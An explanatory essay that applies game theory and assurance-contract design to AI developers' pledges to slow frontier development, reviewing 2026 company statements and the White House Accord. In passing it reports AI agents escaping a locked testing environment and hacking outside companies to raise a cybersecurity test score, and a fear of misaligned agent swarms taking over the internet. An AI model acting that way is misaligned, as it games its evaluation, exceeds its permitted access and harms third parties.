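# Assurance contracts, bonds and escrowed penalties for AI restraint pledges

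## Why do AI developers that want to slow down keep racing?

An assurance contract binds its signatories only once a stated number or set of parties, called the threshold, has signed. Crowdfunding works this way. According to Kickstarter's *What are the basics?*, people who back a creative project on the crowdfunding website pay nothing unless the project reaches its funding goal. A deposit is money or another asset that a signatory hands over in advance and loses if it breaks its promise. In escrow, a neutral party called the escrow agent holds the deposit and releases it only on agreed conditions. Many British tenants know this arrangement from renting a home. RICS, the surveyors' professional body, describes custodial schemes in which a protection provider keeps the tenant's deposit until the landlord and tenant agree who should get it or an adjudicator decides. According to the British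 government's guidance page *Tenancy deposit protection*, both sides submit evidence and the adjudicator's decision is final.

Both tools are meant for parties that would keep a promise if they could count on others to keep it too. In 2026 several frontier developers, the companies that build AI models at or near the most capable level, said they would slow down if their rivals verifiably did the same, but no agreement binds any of them to do so. Fortune (2026) reported that in July more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". Pacing means slowing development without stopping it. The signatories say no company or country slows down on its own because of "intense competitive pressure"; the newsletter thezvi reprinted their full statement in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. Axios'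 *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* explains the problem using game theory, the mathematical study of choices that depend on what others choose. That diagnosis determines what a restraint pledge, a developer's promise to slow, pause or limit some part of its work, would need in order to hold.

### A game with four developers

Suppose four developers each decide whether to race or hold back. Each developer that holds back makes everyone safer, which is worth 5 to every developer, including itself, but it also loses 10 in sales and competitive position. If m developers hold back, a developer that races gets 5m and one that holds back gets 5m − 10.

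Each of the four developers gets 0 if they all race and 10 if they all hold back. A developer that races while the other three hold back gets 15, and one that holds back alone gets −5.

Take any one developer and suppose that k of the other three hold back. Racing gives it 5k, while holding back gives it 5(k + 1) − 10, which is 5k − 5. Racing is better by 5 whatever the others do, so all four race and end with 0, though each would have had 10 if all four had held back. The group would gain from each additional developer that held back, because that developer would give up 10 to produce 20 in benefits, but the developer itself would receive only 5 of the 20.

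The developer that collects 15 while three others hold back is free-riding, or benefiting from others' restraint without holding back itself. This requires no malice or ignorance, and a chief executive can believe every word of the July statement and still race. The equal payoffs are a simplification, since real developers differ in size, in how far ahead they are and in how much danger they see. More elaborate models give similar results. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, finds that one lab's restraint achieves much less than a common rule.

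### Prisoner's dilemma, stag hunt and chicken

The game above is a prisoner's dilemma. Each developer does better by racing, whatever the others do, but all of them are worse off if everyone races than if everyone holds back. Small changes to the payoffs produce quite different games.

Suppose first that the danger disappears only when nobody races, so that full restraint brings each developer an extra 10. If the other three hold back, a developer now gets 20 by holding back too and 15 by racing. This is a stag hunt, named after a story in which hunters can catch a stag only by working together, and each will settle for a rabbit if he doubts the others. Each developer does best to hold back if all the others do, and to race otherwise.

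Suppose instead that the original payoffs hold, except that when all four race, an accident leaves each with −10. A lone restrainer still gets −5, but that now beats the −10 from joining the race. This game is called chicken, after the contest in which two drivers head toward each other and each hopes the other will swerve. In the stable outcome, one developer holds back and gets −5 while the other three race and get 5 each, so every developer wants someone else to hold back.

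| Payoff to one developer | No other holds back | One other does | Two others do | All three others do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma, racing | 0 | 5 | 10 | 15 |
| Prisoner's dilemma, holding back | −5 | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| Stag hunt, racing | 0 | 5 | 10 | 15 |
| Stag hunt, holding back | −5 | 0 | 5 | 20 |
| Chicken, racing | −10 | 5 | 10 | 15 |
| Chicken, holding back | −5 | 0 | 5 | 10 |

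All three games plausibly describe AI development. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of test scenarios for AI models, classifies capability races as prisoner's dilemmas, brinkmanship as chicken and the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt.

The remedies differ because, in a stag hunt, a developer that is sure the others will cooperate has no reason to cheat. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an August 2026 essay by a philosophy teacher, concludes that a treaty in such a game would strictly speaking need only verification and assurance, not enforcement. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) calls the same structure a trust dilemma and points out that one player can bring the other in by credibly promising to cooperate if the other does. An assurance contract extends this kind of promise to several parties.

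A developer still needs strong assurance that its rivals will hold back. In the stag hunt above, it gains 5 by holding back if all three rivals do the same and loses 5 otherwise, so holding back is worthwhile only if the chance that all three comply is above 50 percent. If the rivals decide independently, each must be about 80 percent likely to hold back.

Assurance does not solve a prisoner's dilemma, because a developer that is certain the others will hold back still gains 5 by racing. A signatory that races has to lose more than 5, which is the purpose of a deposit. In a game of chicken, assurance can even do harm, because a developer that would have held back to avoid the accident can safely race once it knows that another will give way.

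### When would a developer stop in its own interest?

The game AI developers are playing depends heavily on how much danger one more racer adds. In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, Conitzer (2026) considers two players deciding whether to start recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs a better successor, which then designs a better one again. A player that starts gains a benefit of 1 and inflicts expected damage r on both players.

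If the damage from two projects adds up, starting changes a player's own payoff by 1 − r, whatever the other player does. With r at 3/4, this is a prisoner's dilemma, so both start and each ends with −1/2 instead of 0. With r at 3/2, a player loses more than it gains by starting, so each would stop without any agreement.

At the other extreme, one project is enough to ruin everybody and a second makes things no worse. Setting r to 3/2 then gives a stag hunt. Conitzer compares this to a duplex whose builders may have used extremely flammable materials. Neither tenant would light candles if living there alone. But if one tenant lights them anyway, the other's candles don't change whether the house burns, so the other might as well enjoy some too. Conitzer finds it strange that both tenants would end up lighting candles, and suggests they do so out of habit. They always used to light tiny candles,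 and they carry on now that the shops sell only large ones. Conitzer thinks the right model for AI probably lies somewhere between the two extremes.

The philosophy teacher's essay uses a simple two-player model to show how large the risk must be before a developer does better to hold back when its rival does too. Let W be the value of winning and D the size of the loss if the winner's AI escapes control and destroys everything. If the rival has paused, building is a bad bet once the probability of that disaster exceeds W/(W + D). This threshold is 10 percent if the disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, and 1 percent if it is 99 times as bad. According to the essay, Amodei and Elon Musk have both given probabilities of 10 percent or more.

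*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a report from the research organization RAND, describes a similar threshold for two countries. A country gains (0.5 − x)(A − B) by accelerating against a cautious rival, where A is the payoff for arriving first, B is the payoff for arriving second, and x is the chance that a cautious country still wins against one that accelerates. If this gain exceeds c, the damage that hurried development does to both countries, they face a prisoner's dilemma. If c is larger, mutual caution becomes stable. For example, if x is 0.3 and the gap between the two payoffs is 10, mutual caution is stable when the shared damage exceeds 2. Mutual acceleration also remains stable, however, which is why the report puts so much weight on verification.

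*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) makes the fullest case for stopping out of self-interest. Two of its seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns to prohibit superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all economically relevant domains. In the paper's model, two states each choose to pause or race. A safe win is worth 1, a safe loss is worth 1 − W, and C is the cost of an uncontrolled system. A racing state that wins keeps control of its system with probability s, set at 0.85. When both states choose the same policy, each loses with probability L. Racing also brings a speed advantage, B = (1 − s)/σ, where σ is the uncertainty about whether and how anyone can build the technology.

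A state prefers to pause alongside a pausing rival if

C ≥ [W/(1 − s)] × (1 − e^(−B)) × L − 1

and it prefers to pause even while its rival races if

C ≥ [sW/(1 − s)] × (e^B − 1) × L − 1.

For evenly matched states in a winner-takes-all race (L = 0.5, W = 1) with uncertainty σ = 0.1, these conditions imply that both states race if the cost is below about 1.6, and that each stops whatever the other does if it is above about 8.9. Between those thresholds they are in a stag hunt, where each will pause only if the other does. Doubling the uncertainty lowers the thresholds to about 0.8 and 2.2, because neither state can then be confident that sprinting would win. A smaller prize for the winner also lowers both.

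An uneven race is harder to stop. If the leader has an 88 percent chance of winning and σ is again 0.1, the leader will pause on its own once C passes about 1.4, but the laggard will not join until C reaches about 3.6. Between those values, the leader stops and the laggard keeps racing. Roussel and colleagues call this situation "Subversion", and a leading developer has reason to worry about it.

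These results concern states that choose once, know the true cost and face a single rival. The authors expect additional players to leave less room for a pause. Companies raise a further difficulty because a firm that counts only its own profits can lose no more than those profits in a catastrophe, whereas a state may count its citizens' lives. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two profit-maximizing firms that choose how fast to develop while safety research advances at a fixed rate. Once the more capable firm gets ahead of safety research, a disaster that would end both firms' profits becomes possible. When the risk is low, only racing is an equilibrium. At intermediate risk, both racing and pacing are equilibria, and at high risk only pacing is. The result is weaker if a firm can hide its progress until deployment, because it can then build a larger lead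 before its rival responds.

### The prize that keeps the race going

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches nearly the opposite conclusion, that greater danger does nothing to hold rivals back. A catastrophe ruins the winner and the loser alike, so the expected harm cancels out when each player compares deploying with waiting. The choice then depends only on the prize, which in a winner-takes-all race goes to whoever deploys first. Greater danger also widens what Tan calls the "suicide region", the range of conditions in which rational players deploy even though they expect to lose by it.

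AI developers have financial and geopolitical incentives to keep racing. By the summer of 2026, roughly 40 percent of the stock market was tied to expectations about AI, according to Axios, and American developers and policymakers feared that slowing alone would let China take the lead. A developer can profit from speed even without reaching superintelligence. In a repeated version of the RAND model, the countries also earn returns along the way. If acceleration increases those returns, the shared danger must be correspondingly larger for mutual caution to be stable.

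Tan's argument holds in the flammable house if the neighbor is certain to light candles. The risk of fire then cancels out, and lighting one's own is better however large that risk is. If the neighbor will refrain, the risk does not cancel out, because one's own candles are the only source of danger. Tan assumes that a race is already under way and that the opponent will accelerate by default. That fairly describes the industry in 2026, but a credible agreement could change what rivals expect of one another. An agreement would do much less to reduce the prize for winning, or to sway a developer that considers the risk small.

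A single developer can undo the restraint of all the others. Suppose three of the four developers have the stag hunt payoffs in the table, while the fourth doubts that full restraint would remove any extra danger and so keeps the prisoner's dilemma payoffs. The fourth races whatever the others do. The other three then cannot get the 20 that made restraint worthwhile, and each does better by 5 if it races too. All four end up with 0, although three would have kept their word without any penalty and the fourth would have preferred the 10 it gets when everyone holds back.

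## What have AI companies promised, and on what conditions?

A developer that offers to slow down if its rivals do is in effect claiming to be in a stag hunt. Outsiders can't easily check this claim, because a developer with prisoner's dilemma payoffs could make the same offer and keep racing. The wording of these offers therefore matters. A binding restraint pledge has to specify who must join, what starts and ends the duty to hold back, who checks compliance, who judges an alleged breach, and what the penalty for a breach is. AI companies have made promises about restraint since 2018, but none specifies all five.

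### Promises that did not wait for rivals

OpenAI made one of the earliest restraint pledges in its 2018 charter. The company worried that the last stage of developing artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defined as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, would become a race with no time for safety precautions. It promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with that project and start helping it. The charter's example of a trigger, meaning an event that starts or ends the duty to hold back, was a better-than-even chance of success within two years. OpenAI left the details to case-by-case agreements.

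This pledge applies when a rival is ahead, unlike the later offers, which depend on a rival's restraint. The company that is behind would give way, and if every such company did so, the leader could slow down without losing its place. But OpenAI alone would decide whether a rival was close enough to AGI and careful enough to deserve help, so it would never have to give way if it thought poorly of its rivals' safety work.

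In May 2024 sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit that the British and South Korean governments held in Seoul. The signatories included Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu AI. Each company agreed to publish a safety framework stating what level of risk it would consider intolerable. It also agreed not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the model's risk below that level. No signatory made this promise depend on what its rivals did. However, each company set its own limits, so it had a large say in how much the promise would restrict it.

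Anthropic made a similar promise in its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, committing to pause the training of more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind their capabilities. It dropped the promise when it rewrote the policy in February 2026. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told Time magazine that it made little sense for Anthropic to bind itself alone while competitors were racing ahead. His reason corresponds to the −5 payoff that a lone restrainer receives in the four-developer game. A safety promise that doesn't depend on what rivals do becomes harder to keep as they speed up, and a company can usually rewrite its own policy.

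### Anthropic's conditional offer

Anthropic took its rivals into account in its next statement on the subject, *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026. In it, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark argued that AI was already speeding up its own development. Claude, the company's model, had written more than 80 percent of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase in May. The typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024, although Favaro and Clark thought this almost certainly overstated the gain in productivity. They wrote that humans would face a greater risk of losing control of AI systems if those systems came to design their own successors.

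Anthropic makes the offer in one sentence near the end. If developers had systems for verifying one another's restraint, it wrote, "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause", provided that other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did so too. An analysis in Lawfare, a website on law and national security, described this as a market leader stating its readiness to halt its most lucrative products if competitors did the same. That overstates the offer, because "we expect that we would" is a forecast of the company's own behavior, which could turn out wrong without anyone breaking a promise. The offer also applies only if rivals slow down and somebody has first built the means of checking that they have.

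Anthropic was more specific about what an agreement would need. Several well-resourced labs at or near the frontier, in more than one country, would have to stop under the same conditions, and each would have to be able to check that the others had stopped. Developers can hide a training run far more easily than a state can hide a missile silo, and whoever continued in secret could take the lead. Anthropic also said that a credible pause must specify what triggers it, what lifts it and who adjudicates. The company therefore raised four of the five questions, but gave only a rough answer to who must join and left the other three open. It did not mention what the penalty for a breach should be.

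Anthropic also explained why it would not go first. One lab could pause immediately, but this would mainly "change who the front-runner is". Roussel and colleagues call this situation, where the leader stops and the laggard races on, "Subversion". Anthropic did promise, without conditions, that its internal research arm, the Anthropic Institute, would study the problem with others and take action to help build the systems that a credible slowdown needs, though The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) noted that the company gave no specifics. OpenAI had argued for a different approach in its own report the day before.

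### The employees' request

By the end of July, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, sounded closer to Anthropic's position. On July 21 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a locked testing environment and hacked into at least two outside companies, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. The agents were trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Axios reported that Altman said the breach had forced OpenAI to pause its model training. He later told a podcast that developers "may have to pace the rate of AI development" so that society could prepare for new capabilities, but he did not promise to do so or say what would trigger a slowdown.

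The employees' statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), came out the same month. It has 1,171 signatories according to its website, though Fortune reported more than 1,200. They include some of the industry's most senior researchers, such as Jakub Pachocki and Shengjia Zhao, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and Kaplan and Amodei of Anthropic. Their only request is that the American government support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development.

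None of the signatories promised to slow anything down. Few of them could have promised this on behalf of their employers, and those who added comments did so in a personal capacity.

The statement may still have done some good. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, signed because it "helps establish common knowledge" that the industry might need ways to coordinate. Something is common knowledge when everybody knows it, knows that the others know it, and so on. In a stag hunt, whether a developer holds back depends on how likely it thinks its rivals are to do the same. Hearing a rival's chief scientist ask for the means to slow down should raise that estimate, though perhaps only a little, because chief scientists don't usually make the final decision on how fast their company moves. Schulman also wanted the labs to start designing such mechanisms voluntarily,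 before the government got involved.

### Amodei's three steps, and the replies

On September 12, Anthropic's chief executive went further than his company had in June, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that developers must slow the rate at which they improve their models' capabilities (Amodei 2026). His first reason was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation of AI. His second was that in the Hugging Face incident, a swarm of agents had attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, an equally misaligned but more capable swarm could use a network of hijacked computers to take over the entire internet.

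Amodei also answered an old objection to pausing, that developers would not know what to do with the extra time. He thought the objection was right in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous behavior. Current models do show such behavior, so he thinks an extra year or two of research before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

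The plan has three steps, which Amodei said need not come strictly in order:

1. Each frontier developer gives a team of outside evaluators ongoing access like that of an employee, so that they can verify its safety practices and commitments. Anthropic committed itself to this at once and called on governments to require the same of its competitors.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked AI progress. Amodei warned that some useful forms of coordination are legally challenging and will need government support.
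3. The United States and other democracies try to reach an understanding with authoritarian governments, as far as that is possible.

Anthropic committed only to the first step, which is to let others monitor it. The slowdown comes in the second step and depends on rivals and governments. Amodei had also changed his position on who must join. In June, Anthropic wanted labs in multiple countries to stop together. Under his September position, a group of companies from democratic countries could start, which requires fewer signatories but leaves Chinese developers free to continue. Amodei found this tolerable because he thought a coordinated slowdown could happen without the United States losing its lead.

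Altman and Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX and xAI, both responded favorably to the essay, according to Karpf (2026) in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*. The blogger Trent (2026), in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee*, adds Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and says all three replied within hours. In *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI*, an analysis for the entertainment-industry site TheWrap, Cheng (2026) called this a rare moment of agreement among the major labs and warned that other forces were still pushing for speed. Agreeing with the essay committed nobody to anything, but the heads of four of the leading developers had now publicly favored slowing down, and any agreement would have to draw its first signatories from that group.

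### The White House Accord

Two and a half weeks later, on September 29, most of these companies did sign a joint document, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is President Donald Trump's preferred term for AI. Trump signed alongside Sundar Pichai of Google, Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Musk for xAI, and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. The webindia123 article *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), which quotes much of the text, reports that the six executives came to the White House after tech executives suggested slowing frontier development.

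The companies agreed to put four layers of controls and audits in place:

- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, covering cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and that keep models from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways
- an internal team that makes sure those controls work and that someone fixes any problems
- an independent external auditor or evaluator who assesses the same controls
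- an independent committee of the company's board of directors, which receives reports from all of them and ensures that the company deals with what they find

They also agreed to meet regularly to update safety standards and acknowledged that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time.

The signatories did not agree to slow down or to face any penalty. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord creates no new regulatory requirements, and that Trump called it morally binding and said AI firms should police themselves. If an external auditor finds that a company's controls have failed, the auditor reports to a committee of that company's board. The other five signatories have no say and no right to a remedy.

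Amodei told reporters the accord was only "a start", while Trump's AI adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Amodei's assessment seems more accurate. Still, the accord could help anyone hoping to build a restraint agreement, because the same external auditors could in principle check a promise about pace as well as one about controls. The regular meetings are also the nearest thing the industry has to a place where rivals could negotiate such an agreement.

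### What Anthropic then did alone

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on November 30, outlined a federal law based on five principles. Developers would have to assess risks, submit to tests and audits, and give embedded evaluators access. The law would also limit how fast they may use AI to improve AI, and would slow frontier development more generally. Most of this is a request for government action, like the employees' statement in July, but far more detailed. Amodei also announced that Anthropic had started to follow the principles voluntarily and hoped to formalize its steps over time.

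Two of those steps slow Anthropic down. The company will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one, and it has delayed the main training phase of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The technology writer Parekh (2026), in *AI*, drawing partly on Reuters, compares the 14 days with the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants the law to require. Anthropic's voluntary wait is thus roughly a sixth to a quarter as long as the one he wants for every company. The difference gives a rough idea of how much restraint the company thinks it can exercise without its rivals, although Amodei may have had other reasons for choosing the two figures.

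Anthropic's shares rose about 8 percent in early trading on the news. One morning's movement in a newly listed stock is weak evidence, but investors evidently did not see the delay as a serious loss. Either a few weeks of restraint hurts a leading developer less than the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma suggest, or the wait is too short to restrain it much.

The second essay also moved away from the June offer, in which Anthropic said it expected to slow down or temporarily pause if others did. In September Amodei stressed that pacing does not mean halting training or technical progress, and in November he called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", arguing in part that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. He made an exception that does not depend on rivals. Anthropic would stop if Anthropic itself ever concluded that it was impossible to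 build AI safely. A negotiator who wanted to hold the company to its word would have to ask which statement it stands by, because an agreement to pause needs quite different triggers from an agreement to develop more slowly.

Amodei thinks restraint could spread without any agreement through what he calls a "Race to the Top", in which a company shows that a careful practice is possible and competition for staff and customers pushes others to adopt it. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic, and says those companies then almost always take more interest in it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes this recruiting tactic but objects that a company which leads on safety by staying at the frontier also draws its rivals into a faster race toward superintelligence. The tactic probably works better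 for practices like letting evaluators in, which is fairly easy for a rival and may help it hire, than for giving up months of progress, which is a much larger sacrifice and which few candidates are likely to make a condition of taking a job.

### The statements against the five questions

The table compares the main promises and proposals on the five questions. It leaves out the employees' statement, which creates no duty for anyone.

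| Statement | Who must join | What starts and ends the duty | Who checks | Who judges | Cost of a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter, 2018 | Nobody else | Starts when a safety-conscious rival nears AGI | Nobody | OpenAI | None |
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | Nobody else | A limit on risk that each company sets | The company, with outside evaluators as appropriate | The company | None |
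| Anthropic, June 2026 | Developers at or near the frontier, in several countries | Left open | The developers, using systems not yet built | Left open | Not mentioned |
| Amodei, September 2026 | Developers in democratic countries first | Limits on the rate of progress, still to be agreed | Embedded evaluators | Nobody named in the three steps | None named in the three steps |
| White House Accord, September 2026 | Nobody beyond the six signatories | No duty to slow down | An internal team and an external auditor | A committee of the company's own board | None |

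Anthropic's June statement is the only one in which a company says it would slow down if its rivals did too. The September plan would turn that idea into an arrangement between companies, but Amodei proposed it as something for the industry and governments to work out. The 14-day wait is the most precise about timing, and it does not depend on anyone else joining. The last column has the fewest entries. Amodei does want companies to remain liable for harm they cause through a lack of reasonable care, and argues that complying with a new AI law should not shield them. But they would be liable only once someone had been harmed, so a developer that broke a promise to slow down without causing harm would owe nothing.

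### Do the companies mean it?

Doubts about motive began with the June statement. Fortune (2026) observed that Anthropic had confidentially filed for a stock market listing the week before, and had recently overtaken OpenAI as the most valuable AI lab, at $965 billion. Fortune thought a coordinated pause unlikely because three of the main labs were preparing to sell shares to the public. Others doubted the danger itself, as the headline of Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* indicates. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the industry, questioned the companies' sincerity.

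Trent objects that slowing the frontier protects the leading developer from competition, because if every developer slows equally, the leader stays ahead. Anthropic was arguably in the lead in September, and Amodei himself presented coordinated pacing as a way to gain time without giving up commercial advantage. But the offer can be both self-interested and sincere, since a leader that profits from a slowdown has a good reason to agree to one and keep to it. Trailing companies would be harder to persuade, because they would be agreeing to stay behind and may want something in return.

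Karpf accepts that commercial incentives produce a race to the bottom, and grants that Amodei's concern may be genuine. But he objects to letting the leading company decide how fast everyone develops AI, and asks whether the industry should be allowed to police itself at all. Amodei partly agrees. He wants governments to require embedded evaluators at every frontier developer, and the November essay is an argument for legislation. Karpf's worry applies much more strongly to the White House Accord, under which companies oversee themselves through their own boards.

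Sacks has dared the companies to slow down without waiting for government. Anthropic explained in June how little a pause by one company would achieve, though its later delay shows that it can do something by itself. As for slowing down together, Amodei says the law impedes some of the coordination the companies would need. That is a fair reason for not agreeing on a joint speed limit, but it does not explain why a company that believes in the danger has published no terms on which it would sign such an agreement.

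The companies' conduct is mixed evidence of whether they will put safety ahead of money. Altman said in September that OpenAI would delay its stock market listing until it "could make confident safety decisions", yet Basu notes that the company was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at the time. On the same day, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Anthropic's leaked prospectus laid out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion and warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Amodei says Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. Mowshowitz, who has followed the company closely, thinks it sometimes, but not always, makes sacrifices to do the right thing.

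None of this shows what the executives privately believe, but an agreement could be designed to make their private beliefs matter less. A developer that signs an assurance contract gives up very little if its rivals refuse, so a developer that would slow down alongside the others has little reason not to sign. A developer that was bluffing would have to find an excuse for not signing.

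## How does a pledge that binds only if enough others join work?

In an assurance contract, one of the developers or a neutral body proposes what signatories must do, how many developers must sign, and by what date. Each developer then signs or declines. If enough have signed by the deadline, the contract takes effect and every signatory must hold back. Otherwise it lapses, and the signatories remain free to race.

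Whether developers want to sign depends largely on the threshold. In the four-developer game, each developer that holds back gives all four developers a benefit of 5 each and loses 10 itself. The table shows what one developer gets by signing or declining under three possible thresholds. It assumes that somebody enforces the contract once it takes effect, so signatories hold back, and that all other developers race.

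| Payoff to one developer | No other signs | One other does | Two others do | All three others do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold of four, signing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Threshold of four, declining | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Threshold of three, signing | 0 | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| Threshold of three, declining | 0 | 0 | 0 | 15 |
| Threshold of two, signing | 0 | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| Threshold of two, declining | 0 | 0 | 10 | 15 |

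### Four signatures, three or two

With a threshold of four, a developer that signs gets 10 if everyone else signs and 0 otherwise, so signing never leaves it worse off. In the stag hunt, holding back without a contract made sense only if each rival was about 80 percent likely to do the same. A developer could sign this contract even if it thought each rival was only 1 percent likely to sign.

Nobody signing is still an equilibrium, however, because no developer can do better by changing its own choice alone. If the other three decline, one signature changes nothing. A developer is pivotal, meaning that its choice decides whether the contract takes effect, only when the other three have signed.

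It should help if developers sign publicly, one at a time. Once three have signed, the fourth gains 10 by signing too. The third can foresee this, so it also has reason to sign, and the same reasoning applies to the second and the first.

If the contract needs only three of the four developers, each would rather be the one left out, because the three signatories get 5 each and the outsider gets 15. If all four sign, each gets 10, but any one of them could get 15 by declining, because the contract would still take effect. If only three sign, the contract needs all of them, and any that withdrew would get 0 instead of 5. When the developers decide in turn, the first to refuse gets 15, because the other three must then all sign to get anything.

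If the developers can't settle who stays out, each may in effect decide at random whether to sign. A developer gains 5 by signing when exactly two others sign and loses 5 by signing when all three do. If each signs with probability p, the expected gain and loss are equal when 3p²(1 − p) = p³, which gives p = 3/4. The contract then fails about 26 percent of the time, and each developer's expected payoff is about 6.3, compared with 10 when all four sign.

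A threshold of two is even worse. If only two sign, each gains 10 from their joint restraint but gives up 10, for a net gain of zero, while each outsider gains 10 and gives up nothing. Declining is never worse than signing, and it is better whenever two or more others sign.

A contract in this game is therefore stable only if every signatory is pivotal. A threshold that includes everybody achieves this and prevents free-riding, but it also gives each developer a veto. Suppose the fourth developer sees less danger than the others and values each developer's restraint at 2 instead of 5. If all four signed, it would get 4 × 2 − 10, or −2, so it declines and the other three each miss out on a gain of 10. Even a developer that wants the contract may hold out for a better deal. The last signature gains the other three a total of 30, so the hold-out could demand a large part of that for signing.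 With a threshold of three, the others could go ahead without it and get 5 each.

### Choosing the threshold

Developers might well agree on a high threshold if they chose it before knowing who would end up outside. *The Endogenous Formation of Coalitions to Provide Public Goods* (McEvoy, Cherry and Stranlund, 2011) models this choice as a vote in which each player assumes it is as likely as any other to be in the group that forms. In the four-developer game, a contract with three signatories gives each developer a three-in-four chance of getting 5 as a signatory and a one-in-four chance of getting 15 as the outsider, for an average of 7.5. The average is 5 with two signatories and 10 with four, so every developer should vote for four. A vote for four is harder to win if a developer already knows that it would be the one to stay out of a smaller group.

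Treaty negotiators face a similar choice. Carraro, Marchiori and Oreffice (2003), in *Endogenous Minimum Participation in International Environmental Treaties*, ask why countries with strong incentives to free-ride would agree to a minimum number of members. In their model, countries first set the minimum and then decide whether to sign. The minimum increases participation, although some countries may still stay out.

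Companies that compete in the same market may find agreement harder. *The Design of Voluntary Agreements in Oligopolistic Markets* (Brau and Carraro, 2011) studies agreements to cut emissions in industries with a few large firms. If everyone benefits equally from the cuts, no agreement forms unless a regulator sets a target for the industry. If signatories benefit more than outsiders, an agreement can form, but only with a minimum participation rule. Safety from AI disasters is closer to the case where everyone benefits equally, because it protects a developer that races as well as one that holds back. An AI contract might therefore need to offer signatories something that outsiders don't get, or a government might need to set the overall pace.

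### Streetlights and refunds

Economists have studied this problem as one of privately funding public goods, which people can enjoy without paying for them. In *Participation and the provision of discrete public goods*, Palfrey and Rosenthal (1984) consider a good that is provided only if enough people each make a fixed contribution. Whether or not contributions are refunded when too few people contribute, one equilibrium is for exactly the required number to contribute.

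A refund corresponds to releasing signatories when an assurance contract lapses. Palfrey and Rosenthal find that refunds raise the expected number of contributors when people decide at random whether to contribute. But refunds also create additional equilibria. In the developer game, a lone signatory without a release clause would have to hold back, lose 5 and regret signing. With the clause it loses nothing, so it has no reason to withdraw from a contract that will lapse.

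Refunds may matter less in practice than the theory suggests. Jacobson and Spraggon (2025), in *No Refund, No Problem*, found that average contributions in a threshold game were only weakly higher with automatic refunds than with none. Refunds that contributors could choose to take afterward worked relatively poorly, which is a reason to release developers from a pledge automatically if too few others join. A developer probably cares more about release than these subjects cared about refunds, since it could lose its place in the market by holding back alone.

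Bagnoli and Lipman (1989) argue in *Provision of Public Goods* that people can escape the bad equilibrium. In their example, neighbors each offer any amount they like toward a streetlight. If the offers cover the cost, they get the light, and otherwise everyone gets their money back. Suppose the light costs 1 and two neighbors each value it at 0.6. If both offer nothing, neither can gain by changing alone, because that neighbor would have to pay the full cost of 1 for something worth 0.6.

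Bagnoli and Lipman rule this out in two steps. First, no sensible neighbor offers 0.6 or more, because a smaller offer is never worse and sometimes better. Second, each neighbor knows this about the other, and so knows that an offer of 0.4 or less can never get the light built. Offering more might get it built, and costs nothing if the plan fails. If both reason this way and allow for small mistakes by the other, they get the light in every equilibrium that remains.

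The same reasoning supports a threshold of four. At that threshold, declining is never better than signing and is worse if all three other developers sign, so a developer that avoids such choices will sign. At a threshold of three, the reasoning doesn't settle whether to sign, because signing is better if exactly two others sign and worse if all three do.

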